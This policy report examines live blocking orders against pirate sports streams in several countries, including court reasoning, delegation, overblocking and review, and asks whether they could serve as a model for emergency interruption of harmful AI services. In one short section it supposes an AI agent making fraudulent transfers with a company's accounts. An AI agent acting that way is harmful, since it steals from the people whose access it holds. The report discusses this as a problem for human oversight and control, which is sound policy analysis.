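# Live blocking orders against streaming piracy as a model for emergency action against harmful AI services

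## What is a live blocking order, and why compare it with stopping an AI service?

A live blocking order is an order from a court or regulator that makes internet companies cut off pirate streams of an event while it is being broadcast. It also covers streams found after the order is issued, whose addresses are added to the block list during the event. Sports leagues and broadcasters are the usual applicants. The High Court in London granted the Premier League a live blocking order in 2017. *LFP wins court approval for real-time piracy blocking* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the Paris Judicial Court allowed automatic blocking during matches in France's top two football divisions. A government that has to stop a harmful AI service quickly may face some of the same difficulties as a league trying to stop a pirate stream, so it might consider a similar remedy.

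To stream a Premier League match illegally, a pirate captures the picture from a satellite or cable box, uses software to manage the distribution, and sends out copies from a rented streaming server. People watch on a website, in an app or through a box plugged into the television. For its ruling in *The Football Association Premier League Limited v British Telecommunications PLC* (2017), the High Court of Justice had traffic records from Britain's three largest internet providers. Traffic to the pirate servers jumped for each match, stayed high for about as long as the match lasted and dropped at once afterwards. A block that starts at the final whistle therefore protects almost nothing. Broadcasters were paying £1.7 billion a year for the UK rights at the time, mostly for the ninety minutes of play. The European Commission said in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/1018* (2023) that most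 of the value of live sport in general ends when the event does.

### Why lawsuits and notices come too late

The obvious remedy is to sue the pirate. This is slow even when it works, and often there is nobody to sue. TelevisaUnivision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, went to a federal court in Florida over five services that sold pirated television over the internet. No defendant appeared, as Van der Sar, in *Pirate IPTV Operators Face $32.7 Million Judgment and Self-Expanding Blocking Injunction*, reported. In September 2026 the broadcaster asked for $32.7 million from the six people it could name, who were behind three of the services. The operators of the other two remained unidentified. Fredenslund, Giannini and Marks (2024), in *Study on the Effectiveness and the Legal and Technical Means*, describe this as the normal situation: operators buy domain names anonymously, rent servers in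 countries with weak enforcement and spread the rest of their suppliers over several more. Even after a successful prosecution the site often comes back on other machines. (All three authors have worked for rights holders or for a regulator that orders blocks, but few people on either side of the argument dispute this part of it.)

The quicker remedy is a takedown notice, a message telling a company that it is storing or transmitting an illegal stream and asking for the stream's removal. EU law requires hosting companies to have a procedure for these notices and to act on them in a timely manner. Online platforms, meaning hosts such as social networks and video sites that show their users' material to the public, must also put notices from officially approved reporters first.

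Whether a notice stops a stream before the match ends depends almost entirely on who receives it. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the effects of Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/1018* (2025), online platforms suspended the stream during the event in about 96% of cases. Dedicated server providers, which rent out whole machines, did so in fewer than 10%, as did the remaining hosts and carriers. One broadcaster told the Commission that a single event can draw more than 3,000 illegal streams. It had sent over a million notices to hosting providers, and 1.4% of the streams came down during the event.

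The platforms' good record has a limited effect because they receive few of the notices. The EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) collected data on 27.3 million notices between January 2024 and June 2025, and its *Findings of the monitoring exercise on the European Commission's Recommendation* (2025) reports that only 6% went to online platforms. Overall, 11% of notices led to a suspension, and the arithmetic implies that about half of those suspensions came from the platforms. The other recipients acted on roughly one in sixteen of their notices.

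These numbers come from the rights holders, and the companies that received the notices supplied almost no data. Only one intermediary reported on its notices, in a trial run in early 2024. It had received 856, rejected 773 of them as unsubstantiated and another 65 as incomplete, and its median time to act was 15 minutes. One company's figures prove little, and it could not say whether the notices arrived during live events, but they are a reason not to assume that every ignored notice shows bad faith by the host. EUIPO could not establish why the suspension rate was so low. Much of the rate's fall from 19% in 2024 to 5% in the first half of 2025 is due to a single league's new detection tool, which produced millions of extra notices.

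Rights holders gave the European Commission three explanations of their own: many pirates use infrastructure outside the EU, hosts handle notices slowly at weekends and outside office hours, when football matches take place, and some hosts have little reason to hurry. Prior agreement seems to help. Where a rights holder and an intermediary had already agreed how to send and process notices, 64% of notices led to a suspension, though companies that sign such agreements are probably more willing to begin with.

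### Addresses, names and the companies in between

If the pirate is out of reach and the pirate's host does not respond, the other companies that the stream passes through may still be able to block it. A company that carries or hosts other people's traffic is called an intermediary. What each intermediary can block depends on how a viewer's device finds the stream.

Computers on the internet are reached through IP addresses, which work somewhat like telephone numbers. Websites also have domain names, which are easier to remember, and the domain name system (DNS) translates these names into IP addresses. When someone types a domain name into a browser, their device sends it to a server called a resolver, which returns the IP address the device then connects to. Most people use their internet provider's resolver without knowing it, but anyone can switch to a public one, such as those run by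 Google, Cloudflare and Cisco.

A DNS block makes the resolver refuse to answer a lookup, or give a false answer that leads to an error message or a page explaining the block. The pirate's server keeps running, and anyone who gets its IP address some other way can still connect to it. So courts have begun to order public resolvers to block sites too. Van der Sar reported in *Court Upholds Belgian Pirate DNS Blocking Order, OpenDNS Exit Looms* that a Belgian order obtained by the sports broadcaster DAZN requires Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block pirate sports domains on match days.

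With an IP block, the internet provider discards all traffic to a particular IP address, whether or not the viewer typed a website name. This matters for football because many viewers have moved from web browsers to set-top boxes and apps, which can connect directly to the streaming server's IP address, so there may be no website to block. The High Court of Justice called the streaming server the crucial link because one server may feed several apps and websites, and blocking it disrupts all of them.

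Many parties often share one IP address. In shared hosting, one machine with one address holds many customers' websites. A content delivery network (CDN) does this on a far larger scale. It passes traffic between websites and their visitors and keeps copies of the sites' content close to those visitors, who see the CDN's address instead of the website's own. A pirate who signs up with a CDN hides the real server behind an address that lawful businesses also use, and a league that traces the stream may get no further than the CDN. Wolters Kluwer's *Fighting online piracy in 2025* describes how the resulting IP blocks in Spain reportedly made a payment platform, a supermarket chain and the Royal Spanish Academy's site unusable. Cutting off lawful services along with the target, or in place of it, is called overblocking. A DNS block is narrower because it applies to one name, but it can still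 overblock if the name covers lawful material, and the boxes and apps can bypass it. The extent of overblocking by IP blocks is disputed, though Stan (2026), in *Spain's LALIGA blocks knocked out 500,000+ websites*, reported a very large figure.

The last of the usual intermediaries is the virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, often in another country. The user's internet provider sees only the connection to the VPN, so it cannot check the sites the user visits against its blocklist. VPNs have many ordinary uses, such as protecting a company's remote staff, but French courts have ordered VPN providers to block pirate sites too.

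### From a fixed block to a live one

According to Fredenslund and colleagues, a Danish court in 2006 was the first to order an internet provider to block a copyright-infringing site, and more than 50 countries have since adopted the practice. Early orders of this kind, now called static, name a website that providers must block until further notice. They are somewhat effective against a pirate film library that has spent years building an audience under one name. But the operator can put the same material on another domain, and the rights holder then needs another order.

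A dynamic injunction also covers new addresses and copies of the service, so the rights holder can supply them as they appear without returning to court, as Wolters Kluwer's *Dynamic blocking injunction confirmed by Swedish Patent and Market Court of Appeal* explains. In TelevisaUnivision's Florida case, the preliminary order began with five services and within weeks covered hundreds of domains and dozens of intermediaries. According to EUIPO, national authorities in the EU counted 2,966 injunctions against live-event piracy between January 2024 and June 2025, which led to blocks on 77,262 domains and IP addresses, an average of 26 per injunction.

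A live blocking order is a dynamic injunction that takes effect only while an event is being broadcast, so its list of targets has to be updated fast enough to matter within a couple of hours. The French case shows how large a step this is from an ordinary dynamic order. Until now the French league has had to rely on weekly updates, with officials at the media regulator Arcom checking additional pirate services by hand, so a service that appeared on Saturday could easily outlast the match. A law of 3 August 2026 provides for an automated system under Arcom's supervision, and Musset (2026), in *Ligue 1 : grosse victoire face au piratage*, reported in late November that it was due within weeks. *Website Blocking Injunctions in Flux*, the source of the labels static, dynamic and live used here, found that static orders are uncontested in most European countries, but that countries vary widely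 in whether courts offer the other two and on what terms.

*Website Blocking Injunctions in Flux* notes that the requirements an applicant must meet also differ from country to country. A league whose matches are shown across Europe therefore has to seek orders court by court.

### An order against a company that did nothing wrong

The internet provider in these cases has usually broken no law. In the 2017 Premier League case, most of the defendants supported the application, and some held the broadcasting rights themselves. In the EU, the power to bind such a company comes from Article 8(3) of the Information Society Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001). That article requires member states to let rights holders seek a court order against an intermediary whose services someone else uses to infringe a copyright or a related right, such as a broadcaster's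 right in its broadcast.

The wording does not require fault. According to the directive's preamble, intermediaries are often best placed to end an infringement, and the injunction should be available even where the law exempts them from liability. In a 2014 case about the Austrian provider UPC Telekabel, the EU's Court of Justice held that the provider needs no particular relationship with the infringer, and that blocking measures must be strictly targeted so that they do not hurt users looking for lawful information. The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries, also separates liability from orders. In 2023 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that member states provide injunctions for live sport "regardless of the intermediary's lack of liability".

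This arrangement has two limits. A national court can give orders to internet providers in its own country, so the block has no effect abroad and the pirate's server keeps running. Article 8(3) covers only copyright and related rights, so it gives a judge no power over an AI service that does some other kind of harm. Blocking does not depend on copyright, though. Fredenslund and colleagues mention that countries have used it under other laws against illegal gambling, unsafe products and child sexual abuse material.

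### The comparison with AI

An AI service is an AI model that a company offers over the internet, for example as a chatbot or through a connection that other firms' software uses to send it requests. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on other systems, such as sending email, changing code or making payments, often through accounts and permissions that someone has given it.

Suppose an agent with access to a company's accounts starts making fraudulent transfers on a Saturday night. The company loses money every minute, so a court hearing on Tuesday would come too late, just as blocking a pirate stream does little good after the match has ended. The firm that runs the agent may be abroad, anonymous or closed for the weekend. But the bank can suspend the account, and the cloud company that rents out the computers can probably switch them off. The situation resembles live blocking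 because the harm is fast, the operator is out of reach or slow to act, and a third party can cut access. An emergency interruption, meaning a temporary, legally ordered stop to all or part of an AI service or agent, would use that third party, which need not have done anything wrong, much as Article 8(3) does.

The two cases may be too different for the comparison to be useful. A league knows months ahead when a match will start and roughly when it will end, while an AI emergency has no schedule, and somebody would have to decide when it was over. A league can also identify a pirated stream fairly reliably by comparing it with its own broadcast. Harmful use of an AI service is harder to recognise, and it may come from the same model, at the same address, as a great deal of harmless work.

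The operator of an AI service may also be easier to find than a pirate. A large AI company has an office, lawyers and a reputation, and a direct order to it could be quicker and more precise than any block. By contrast, anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model, because its parameters are public. There may be no single service to cut off, and blocking one address would leave every other copy running.

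## How does a judge authorise blocks on servers that are not yet known?

In March 2017 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Arnold, ordered Britain's six main internet providers to block servers that nobody had yet identified. He approved a description of the servers and a procedure for reporting them. The Premier League and a monitoring company it had hired then decided which servers fitted the description, and the providers blocked them during matches. Canadian judges have since adopted the same division of work and added an outside check on the monitoring company. Judges in Delhi and Florida have issued faster or broader orders after hearing only the broadcaster's side.

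### A description instead of a list

Arnold (2017) gave the reasons for the order in *FAPL v BT*. FAPL is the company that runs the Premier League, and BT was the first of the six providers. Of the four links in a pirate stream (the captured feed, the distribution software, the streaming server and the viewer's app or website), he thought the server was crucial. Earlier English orders had blocked websites, and this was the first aimed at servers. The feed was a poor target because broadcasters could sometimes trace it to the subscriber whose decoder box was leaking and close the account, but rarely before the match ended.

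Targeting servers also helped address the judge's concern about blocking lawful traffic. The league's expert witness said that streaming servers need so much bandwidth, and last for such a short time, that operators use them for almost nothing else. He had never seen one that also ran a website.

Server operators regularly change IP addresses, so a list fixed on the day of the hearing would soon have been out of date. The league's contractor had spent several weeks watching pirate streams with video fingerprinting, software that recognises a broadcast by comparing it with the original. The league used three criteria to pick a subset of the servers the contractor found, and repeated the exercise shortly before the hearing so that the initial list would be current.

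Arnold published two of the three criteria. The league and its contractor had to reasonably believe that the server's sole or main purpose was to give access to pirated Premier League footage. They also had to have no knowledge or reason to believe that anyone was using it for another substantial purpose. The league and four of the providers wanted all three criteria kept secret, because pirates who knew them could avoid the blocks. Arnold accepted that argument for only one, which remains confidential. The list of servers is also confidential, since a reader could deduce the secret criterion from it.

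Both published criteria concern what the league and its contractor believe. If a lawful business shares the server and they have no reason to suspect this, the order permits the block. Protection for such businesses therefore depends on the contractor's checks, for which the judgment sets no minimum standard.

English courts were already letting rights holders update the address of a blocked website when it moved. But in those cases the judge had seen evidence about that particular website, and the rights holder only had to track it to its new address. Here the judge approved blocking a class of servers, which could include machines that did not exist on the day of the hearing. The published terms did not require the league to show a new address to the court before the providers blocked it.

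Arnold limited this delegation mainly by time. The blocks applied only while live match footage was on air. This had become feasible because the contractor could now identify streams almost in real time, and some providers could block and unblock addresses during a match, in some cases automatically. The league had to reset the list each match week, keeping an old server only if the contractor still saw pirated footage there. The order ran from 18 March to 22 May 2017, the end of the season, after which the league would have to return to court with evidence of how it had gone.

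Every hosting company with a blocked address had to receive a notice that week. Hosting companies, server operators, the providers' customers and anyone running a website or streaming service that the order affected could ask the court to change or cancel it. A two-hour block will usually end before anyone can use this right, so the right is more useful against the following week's block.

A judge could use the same technique against an AI service that keeps moving between hosts, provided someone could apply the description within minutes and with very few errors.

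### Did the court have the power?

Section 97A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets the High Court grant an injunction against a service provider that has "actual knowledge of another person using their service to infringe copyright". Arnold split this test into four conditions.

It was settled law that the defendants were service providers. The judge next had to decide whether the people running or using the servers infringed the league's copyright, and he found that both groups did. Viewers infringed because their devices copy the footage into memory as it plays, and a single frame can be enough if it shows a league logo. Operators infringed by deliberately sending the footage to a public that the league had not licensed them to reach. Almost all the servers were abroad, so he also had to find that they were aimed at British viewers. He relied on the surges in British traffic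 during matches, the fact that many of the servers copied British subscription channels, and the advertisements for a British audience that often appeared on websites showing the streams.

The third condition was that the infringers used the defendants' services. Three of the providers had records of heavy traffic to the servers, and Arnold inferred that customers of the other three behaved in the same way.

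The last condition was actual knowledge, which the providers had from the league's letters and notices, from monitoring some of them had done, and from the application for the order. So a rights holder can largely satisfy this condition by writing to the provider before going to court. Arnold treated knowledge that the service was carrying infringing streams as sufficient, and did not ask whether a provider would know about each server the league added later. He noted that all orders under section 97A aim to prevent future infringements.

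### Was it proportionate?

The court had the power to make the order but was not obliged to use it. The main question was whether the order was proportionate, given the rights of everyone it affected. Arnold took this question from a 2016 Court of Appeal ruling in a case brought by the jeweller Cartier, and worked through a series of factors to answer it.

Arnold first considered the rights at stake. The league had its copyright, and he accepted that there was a public interest in protecting it because the league supports sport and adds to the economy. The providers had their freedom to carry on business, but they already had the blocking technology or were acquiring it, so the order would mainly add to their running costs. He did not think there was a significant risk that hackers would retaliate or that overblocking would damage a provider's reputation. Internet users have a right to send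 and receive information, but not to infringe copyright, and he expected the order not to affect lawful traffic.

On effectiveness, the judge relied on evidence that earlier blocks had cut visits to pirate websites, including an academic study of blocks made in 2014. He expected server blocks to do at least as well. No English court had yet tried live blocking, so he could only predict this, and the order's short term was meant to test the prediction.

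Arnold then considered whether viewers would simply switch to another stream. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had recently argued, in a case about The Pirate Bay, that a block can be effective even if other pirate sites exist. Arnold agreed, and added that the league could put new servers on the list as they appeared. The strongest reason for letting the list grow without a judge is that, if every addition needed a hearing, viewers would move to a new server long before the court sat.

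The alternatives to the order were weaker. Takedown notices and anonymous operators posed the usual problems, online marketplaces removed only some listings for pre-loaded boxes, and the police could not pursue every seller. No provider claimed the order was too complicated or expensive, and the court made no order about legal costs.

On barriers to legitimate trade, the league's monitoring showed that almost everything on the servers was commercial television. In some cases the channel's logo was blacked out, which suggested that the operator knew the stream was unauthorised. Arnold accepted that the servers might in theory carry some lawful material, but thought the amount would be tiny and the interruption brief. He singled out the order's short duration as a safeguard.

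### Nobody in court argued against it

BT and Sky held the exclusive UK licences to broadcast Premier League matches. BT also owned two of the other defendants, EE and Plusnet, and Virgin and TalkTalk carried channels that showed the matches. All six defendants had negotiated the wording of the order. Five supported it, and TalkTalk neither supported nor opposed it. The league's barrister accepted that, despite this agreement, the court still had to decide whether the order was justified, because it affected people who were not in court.

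Even so, Arnold called the providers' support strong evidence that the order would not harm their freedom to do business. That seems fair, since BT knows its own costs, although BT and Sky were weighing those costs against income from the same football. Their support is very weak evidence about the risk to a small company whose website happens to be on a blocked server. On that risk, Arnold had evidence from the league's expert and its monitoring. Parts of the evidence were confidential, to protect commercial information and to avoid helping pirates, so outsiders could not test them either.

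No server operator appeared in court. Pirates have an obvious reason to stay away. A lawful business using the same server might have wanted to appear, but the notice went to the hosting company, which might not have passed it on.

Arnold may well have been right that the servers on the first list did nothing but stream. But the league made its case with no opponent in court, and the orders that followed rested on the same kind of evidence.

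### The English renewals

Arnold granted the second Premier League order on 25 July 2017, for the season from 12 August 2017 to 13 May 2018. The league gave evidence that the first order had been very effective and that nobody had found any overblocking. The 1709 Blog (2018), a copyright law blog, noted the following January that the reasons for this renewal did not seem to be freely available, though subscribers to a commercial database could read them.

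In December 2017 UEFA, which runs the Champions League, obtained a similar order covering 13 February to 26 May 2018. BT was then paying about £360 million a season to show UEFA's competitions. *Union Des Associations Européennes De Football v British Telecommunications Plc & Ors* (Arnold, 2017) mentions a fourth selection criterion as an extra safeguard against overblocking but does not describe it. Arnold decided the application without a hearing.

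In July 2018 the Premier League returned to court to change the order, again on paper and with no defendant represented. This time the evidence showed that people had tried to get round the order. Arnold approved two changes in an eight-paragraph judgment, *The Football Association Premier League Ltd v British Telecommunications Plc & Ors* (Arnold, 2018). One adjusted the first criterion in the confidential schedule to cover more servers, though the judgment does not give the new wording. The other briefly delayed the notices to hosting companies, because prompt notice was helping pirates to evade the blocks. The league also reported that it had looked for overblocking and found none.

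The order now delayed the hosting company's notice, which is the main way an innocent customer could learn why its site had been blocked. Arnold had evidence that the problem was genuine, and a short delay may have been a sensible response. But the change helped the league and weakened the protection for third parties, none of whom was there to comment.

Later orders lasted longer and covered less predictable events. In September 2018, Arnold gave a boxing promoter a two-year order in *Matchroom Boxing Ltd & Anor v British Telecommunications Plc & Ors* (Arnold, 2018). Boxing has no fixed season, so the promoter had to tell the providers about each event at least four weeks ahead, and its contractor would look for servers during the seven days before the fight. Arnold acknowledged that this made overblocking a "theoretically greater risk", but accepted the promoter's evidence that there should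 be no real difference in practice. The case is useful for thinking about emergencies because the court made the order without knowing the dates of the events, although it knew what kind of event would trigger a block and who would announce it.

*Sky secures new High Court order to block illegal streams* (Antoniou, 2023) reports that Sky's order of July 2023 covers a range of its channels, so it could protect the first showing of a drama such as *House of the Dragon* as well as cricket. An outside group identifies the sources and passes them to the internet providers, one of which is Sky's own. The case for speed is weaker for drama than for sport, since many people are willing to watch a drama three days late.

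### Canada: providers who objected, and an expert who checked

In Canada's first live blocking case, Rogers, Bell and the Quebec broadcaster TVA asked the Federal Court in July 2021 to order internet providers to block pirate streams of National Hockey League games. Some of those providers belonged to the broadcasters and agreed, but three others, Cogeco, Distributel and Telus, contested the application.

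Some of the objectors' arguments would have applied equally in London. They said the broadcasters could have first tested the system's accuracy on the internet businesses they owned, which served roughly 70% of the residential market. They also said a temporary order would really be permanent, because the broadcasters would never bring the unknown pirates to trial. And they wanted the broadcasters to pay all of the objectors' costs.

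Pentney (2022) granted the order in *Rogers Media Inc. v. John Doe 1*, but not on the terms the broadcasters had proposed. ("John Doe" stands for an unidentified defendant.) Under the three-part Canadian test, the broadcasters had to show a strong case that they would win at trial, harm that money could not later repair, and a balance of convenience in their favour. Pentney drew on the English proportionality factors to assess the balance of convenience.

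The case took almost eleven months. The broadcasters had wanted an order for the start of the season in October, but got one on 27 May 2022, during the playoffs. Pentney treated the small number of remaining games as a reason to grant it, because less blocking would carry less risk.

Compared with the English terms, the Canadian ones did more for the providers:

- They had to block only as many addresses as their existing systems could handle, and could keep some capacity free for dealing with cyberattacks.
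- They could suspend a block to investigate suspected overblocking.
- The broadcasters had to reimburse their reasonable costs, up to $50,000.
- They did not have to check whether an address was correct.

That last term relied heavily on the broadcasters' contractor, Friend MTS, which had also supplied the evidence that blocking in other countries had caused no significant problems. Pentney noted that the company had a financial interest in the result and that, as far as the record showed, nobody had independently verified its work abroad. He chose to "trust but verify" by requiring the broadcasters to hire an independent expert, selected with input from the providers. The expert would review how Friend MTS applied the criteria, test the providers' blocks, collect complaints and assess whether the order worked. The expert's reports would go to the court, with a public version to follow.

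This has some bearing on the English orders too. A later Canadian judgment in a case of the same name, *Rogers Media Inc. v. John Doe 1* (Little, 2024), records that Friend MTS had been doing live blocking for Premier League games since the last part of the 2016–17 season, when Arnold's first order was in force. The published English judgments mention no independent review of Friend MTS's work.

Rogers' *Public Independent Expert Report On Unauthorized NHL Streams* (2022) gives the findings of the Canadian review, led by David Lipkus, a Toronto lawyer who specialises in intellectual property enforcement. Jon Wilkins, a former senior official at the US communications regulator, helped to assess the order's effects. Friend MTS had put 568 addresses on the list. Lipkus's team tested a random sample of 181 during the six games of the Stanley Cup final, comparing captured pictures with the real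 broadcast, and found that 178 were correct matches. The other three had matched other material that the team suspected was pirated, and Friend MTS corrected the mistake at once. Nine of the ten providers complied fully. The team found no genuine complaints, and no third party asked the court to change the order.

The evidence on lawful use is weaker than it appears from the 178 figure. To judge whether an address also had a legitimate use, the team reviewed Friend MTS's own test data and confirmed that 80 addresses had passed all of the company's tests. The team did not run a full port scan, which can reveal other services on a machine, but suggested more comprehensive testing of that kind in future. It therefore independently confirmed that the blocked servers were carrying pirated hockey, but relied much more on Friend MTS for evidence of what else they carried.

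The experts called the order effective because it had cut the supply of pirate streams at low cost. They could not say whether it had reduced the broadcasters' losses, since they had no data on what viewers did after a block. *Court Issues Novel Copyright Order Blocking Live NHL Playoff Streaming, Adds Safeguards*, published by CIPPIC, a public interest clinic that had intervened in the case, had argued that it would be extremely difficult to make such orders standard if the review found overblocking, or found that customers had turned to VPNs instead of subscribing. The review did not find overblocking and could not measure VPN use. The court made further orders for hockey in November 2022, the football World Cup in December and baseball the following summer.

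In July 2024 Little made a two-year order covering hockey, basketball and the Premier League, and this time no provider opposed it. The broadcasters had asked to be able to add other sports without a court decision, ten days after filing the paperwork, unless somebody objected. Little refused, and required anyone who wanted to add a sport to file a motion and show that they held the rights and that the pirates were likely to infringe them. He thought the court could move quickly enough in urgent cases.

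He did let Friend MTS update the confidential material used to choose targets without a court order, provided that it applied criteria he had examined and the broadcasters filed an explanation of any additions. He reasoned that this changed only the means of blocking, whereas adding a new sport would widen what the order protected. His reasoning is probably the clearest statement in these cases of what a judge can safely delegate.

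Little again named Lipkus as the independent expert, but gave him a narrower job. Lipkus was to report after one year and at the end on how Friend MTS applied the criteria, and within fifteen business days if he found a serious problem. The broadcasters would now provide the data on complaints and effectiveness.

### Delhi and Florida: less time, less argument

The Delhi High Court has developed what Indian lawyers call a "dynamic+" injunction, which covers websites that have not yet appeared and works that do not yet exist, such as footage of a future match. Indian orders can also come very quickly. Zee, an Indian broadcaster, confirmed its rights to the 2026 World Cup on 1 June, according to Chambers' *FIFA World Cup 2026 Piracy Crackdown* (2026), which describes the resulting order as a dynamic injunction. Rogue websites were already advertising streams. On 3 June, eight days before the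 opening match, Justice Saurabh Banerjee granted an order against five of them, according to Srivastava's *Delhi High Court protects Zee Entertainment's broadcasting rights over FIFA World Cup* (2026). He made the order ex parte, without first hearing the websites, on the basis of a prima facie case, one that looks sound before the other side has answered. He also directed internet providers to block access, according to Outlook India's *Delhi HC granted Zee an injunction protecting FIFA World Cup 2026 rights* (2026).

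The Canadian broadcasters waited almost eleven months for what Zee got in two days. An emergency needs this kind of speed. But nobody questioned Zee's evidence first, so any testing of it would have to come after the blocks had begun.

A Delhi order can also take effect outside India. In June 2025 the streaming company DAZN obtained one to protect the Club World Cup, and it bound both Indian internet providers and foreign domain registrars, including Namecheap. TorrentFreak's *Indian FIFA Club World Cup Piracy Blocking Order Felt Globally* (2025) reported that several pirate sites became unreachable worldwide. Unlike a block by an internet provider, a registrar's suspension of a domain applies everywhere, including in countries whose courts never considered the matter.

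The TelevisaUnivision case in Florida began just as quickly. *TelevisaUnivision Sues To Stop Pirated World Cup Streams* (Bolado, 2026) reported that the broadcaster sued on 4 June 2026, a week before the World Cup began. The judge granted a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction, the next day. The preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case is decided, followed on 24 July, according to the court papers cited in Piracy Monitor's *A US Operation Offsides blocking case* (2026). The World Cup had ended on 19 July, so any blocking that the court ordered during the tournament rested on the restraining order, not on the much broader injunction.

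(Piracy Monitor also gets two things wrong. It states that nobody had filed a lawsuit, when the complaint of 4 June was one. And it links the blocks to Operation Offsides, which, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Hundreds of Internet Domains*, was a government operation to seize domains that illegally streamed the World Cup.)

The United States has no site-blocking law like England's, and the July injunction looks quite different from Arnold's. Its schedule of targets is about 28 pages long. The order also covers any "comparable system", existing or future, through which the defendants give access to the broadcaster's programmes or to World Cup content, whatever its name or technology. It applies to companies that receive notice of it, and lists internet providers, hosts, CDNs, cloud companies, app stores, payment processors, search engines and domain registrars,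 among others. The passage describing the targets contains no match windows and no weekly reset. It ties future systems to the defendants and people working with them, which limits it somewhat, but a payment company or host that receives a notice has to judge for itself whether a new service is connected to people who never came to court.

On 4 September the broadcaster asked the same court for an even broader permanent injunction. Van der Sar reported that the proposed order would let the broadcaster add new defendants without a judge's approval. Little, by contrast, had refused to let Canadian broadcasters add even a new sport on their own authority.

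## Who decides what is blocked during a match, and who checks the decision?

In Italy, a rights holder can make internet providers across the country block an address within half an hour, and no official reviews the request first. In France, the media regulator Arcom has until now checked additions to the blocklist by hand. In Spain, a judge approved the blocking in December 2024, and the football league has supplied the addresses since.

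All three countries settle the legal authority before the match, but they differ in who checks an address before providers block it, how long the block lasts, and what its owner can do about a mistake.

| | Italy | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises blocking | AGCOM, the communications regulator | A court | A court |
| Who supplies the addresses | Rights holders | Rights holders | LaLiga, the football league |
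| Who checks an address first | Nobody | Arcom, by hand until now | No public body |
| How fast | 30 minutes at most | Weekly updates until now; real time planned | Automatically, on match days |
| When the block ends | No fixed end | After a set period; at the end of the event under the planned system | When the match ends |
| Who learns of it | AGCOM and the providers; since 2025, anyone who looks up the address | Arcom and the providers | The providers |
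| Who can undo it | AGCOM or the administrative courts | Arcom or the courts | LaLiga or the courts |

### Italy: thirty minutes and no check

Both chambers of the Italian parliament voted unanimously for Law 93/2023, which lets AGCOM order blocks without going to court. The law has a faster procedure for urgent cases, including live sport and the first showing of a film. In these cases AGCOM decides without first hearing the other side, normally within three days of the application, and providers have at most 24 hours to comply (Lorusso, *Poteri pubblici e privati nella tutela del diritto d'autore online*, 2024). AGCOM issued *Determina 14/26/DDA* (2026) in one such case, after the International Olympic Committee applied on 28 January 2026, shortly before the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina.

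So far this resembles the London procedure, with a regulator in place of the judge. The bigger difference is how new addresses are added to the list. The rights holder enters them in Piracy Shield, an automated platform that sends them simultaneously to AGCOM and the providers. The providers have 30 minutes to block them. The law originally required AGCOM to send the additions to the providers itself. An amendment later in 2023 moved this step to the platform and deleted the words "where technically possible" from the duty to block.

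Each request on the platform, known as a ticket, must include evidence of the pirate stream. The platform stores the evidence but sends out the block automatically, and neither AGCOM nor the provider assesses anything beforehand, according to Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues in *90th Minute*. The law makes the rights holder fully responsible for the accuracy of the ticket.

Any check therefore comes after the damage. On the evening of Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder submitted the address drive.usercontent.google.com, and Italians lost access to Google Drive and YouTube for several hours. Almost anyone who had read the address before the block would have noticed the word "google" and questioned the request. AGCOM later sent the rights holder a warning. CCIA Europe's *Concerns regarding proposed amendments to the Italian Piracy Shield platform* (2025), a submission from a trade association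 of internet companies, infers from the warning that the rights holder had filed its evidence too soon after the event.

The thirty-minute limit is also a third of a ninety-minute match. If a rights holder sends a ticket at kick-off and the providers use all of it, pirate viewers see most of the first half. A ticket sent an hour into the match may achieve nothing before the final whistle. Yet CCIA Europe argues that thirty minutes is too short for a provider to verify a request, and it does seem too short for dozens of providers to make their own enquiries.

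A late block can still be useful in the next match if it stays in place, and in Italy it usually does. AGCOM does not publish its list, so Sommese and colleagues used a copy leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub, which they checked against AGCOM's lookup page and a similar page run by an Italian internet provider. Between February 2024 and 4 June 2025 the platform had blocked 10,918 IP addresses, and 98.6% of them were still on the list on that last date. More than half of the domain names had been removed, but the researchers suspect that AGCOM did this mostly to make room, because the platform could originally hold only 18,000 names. By January 2026 the totals had reached about 65,000 domain names and 14,000 IP addresses, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*.

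Pirates often use rented addresses. When the rental ends, the next customer inherits the block.

### What counts as a pirate address?

Law 93/2023 originally allowed IP blocks only on addresses "univocally" devoted to illegal activity, which in effect meant addresses with no other use. In October 2024 parliament relaxed this to addresses used predominantly for illegal activity, without defining "predominantly".

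The missing definition matters a lot when websites share an address. Suppose that a CDN uses one address for a single pirate stream and a thousand small shops. Almost all the websites on that address are lawful, but almost all the data it carries on a Sunday evening may be illegal. The rights holder filling in the ticket can choose either measure, and nobody will question the choice for at least half an hour.

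Even the stricter wording had not prevented mistakes. In February 2024, while the test still included "univocally", the platform blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a large CDN, and cut off the many lawful websites that shared it. Having someone other than the claimant apply the test probably matters more than its wording.

### Getting off the Italian list

Piracy Shield launched without a procedure for requesting the removal of an address. Since the October 2024 amendment, the owner can ask AGCOM to lift the block, subject to a five-day limit, but has to show that nothing illegal is happening at the address and may wait for days. The rights holder, by contrast, gets a nationwide block in half an hour on its own word.

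The owner also has to know about the block. AGCOM has reportedly refused several freedom-of-information requests for the full list. Its lookup page, which opened in 2025, shows whether an address is on the list. That helps an owner who already suspects a block, but a small firm abroad whose Italian customers have stopped visiting will probably check its own server first.

Elisa Giomi, an AGCOM commissioner, publicly called for the platform's suspension after the major errors. She also cast the only vote against the €14.2 million fine that AGCOM imposed on Cloudflare around the start of 2026. In June 2026, a commissioner disputed the official figures. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) compares those figures with a study that found 510 legitimate sites blocked for an average of 320 days.

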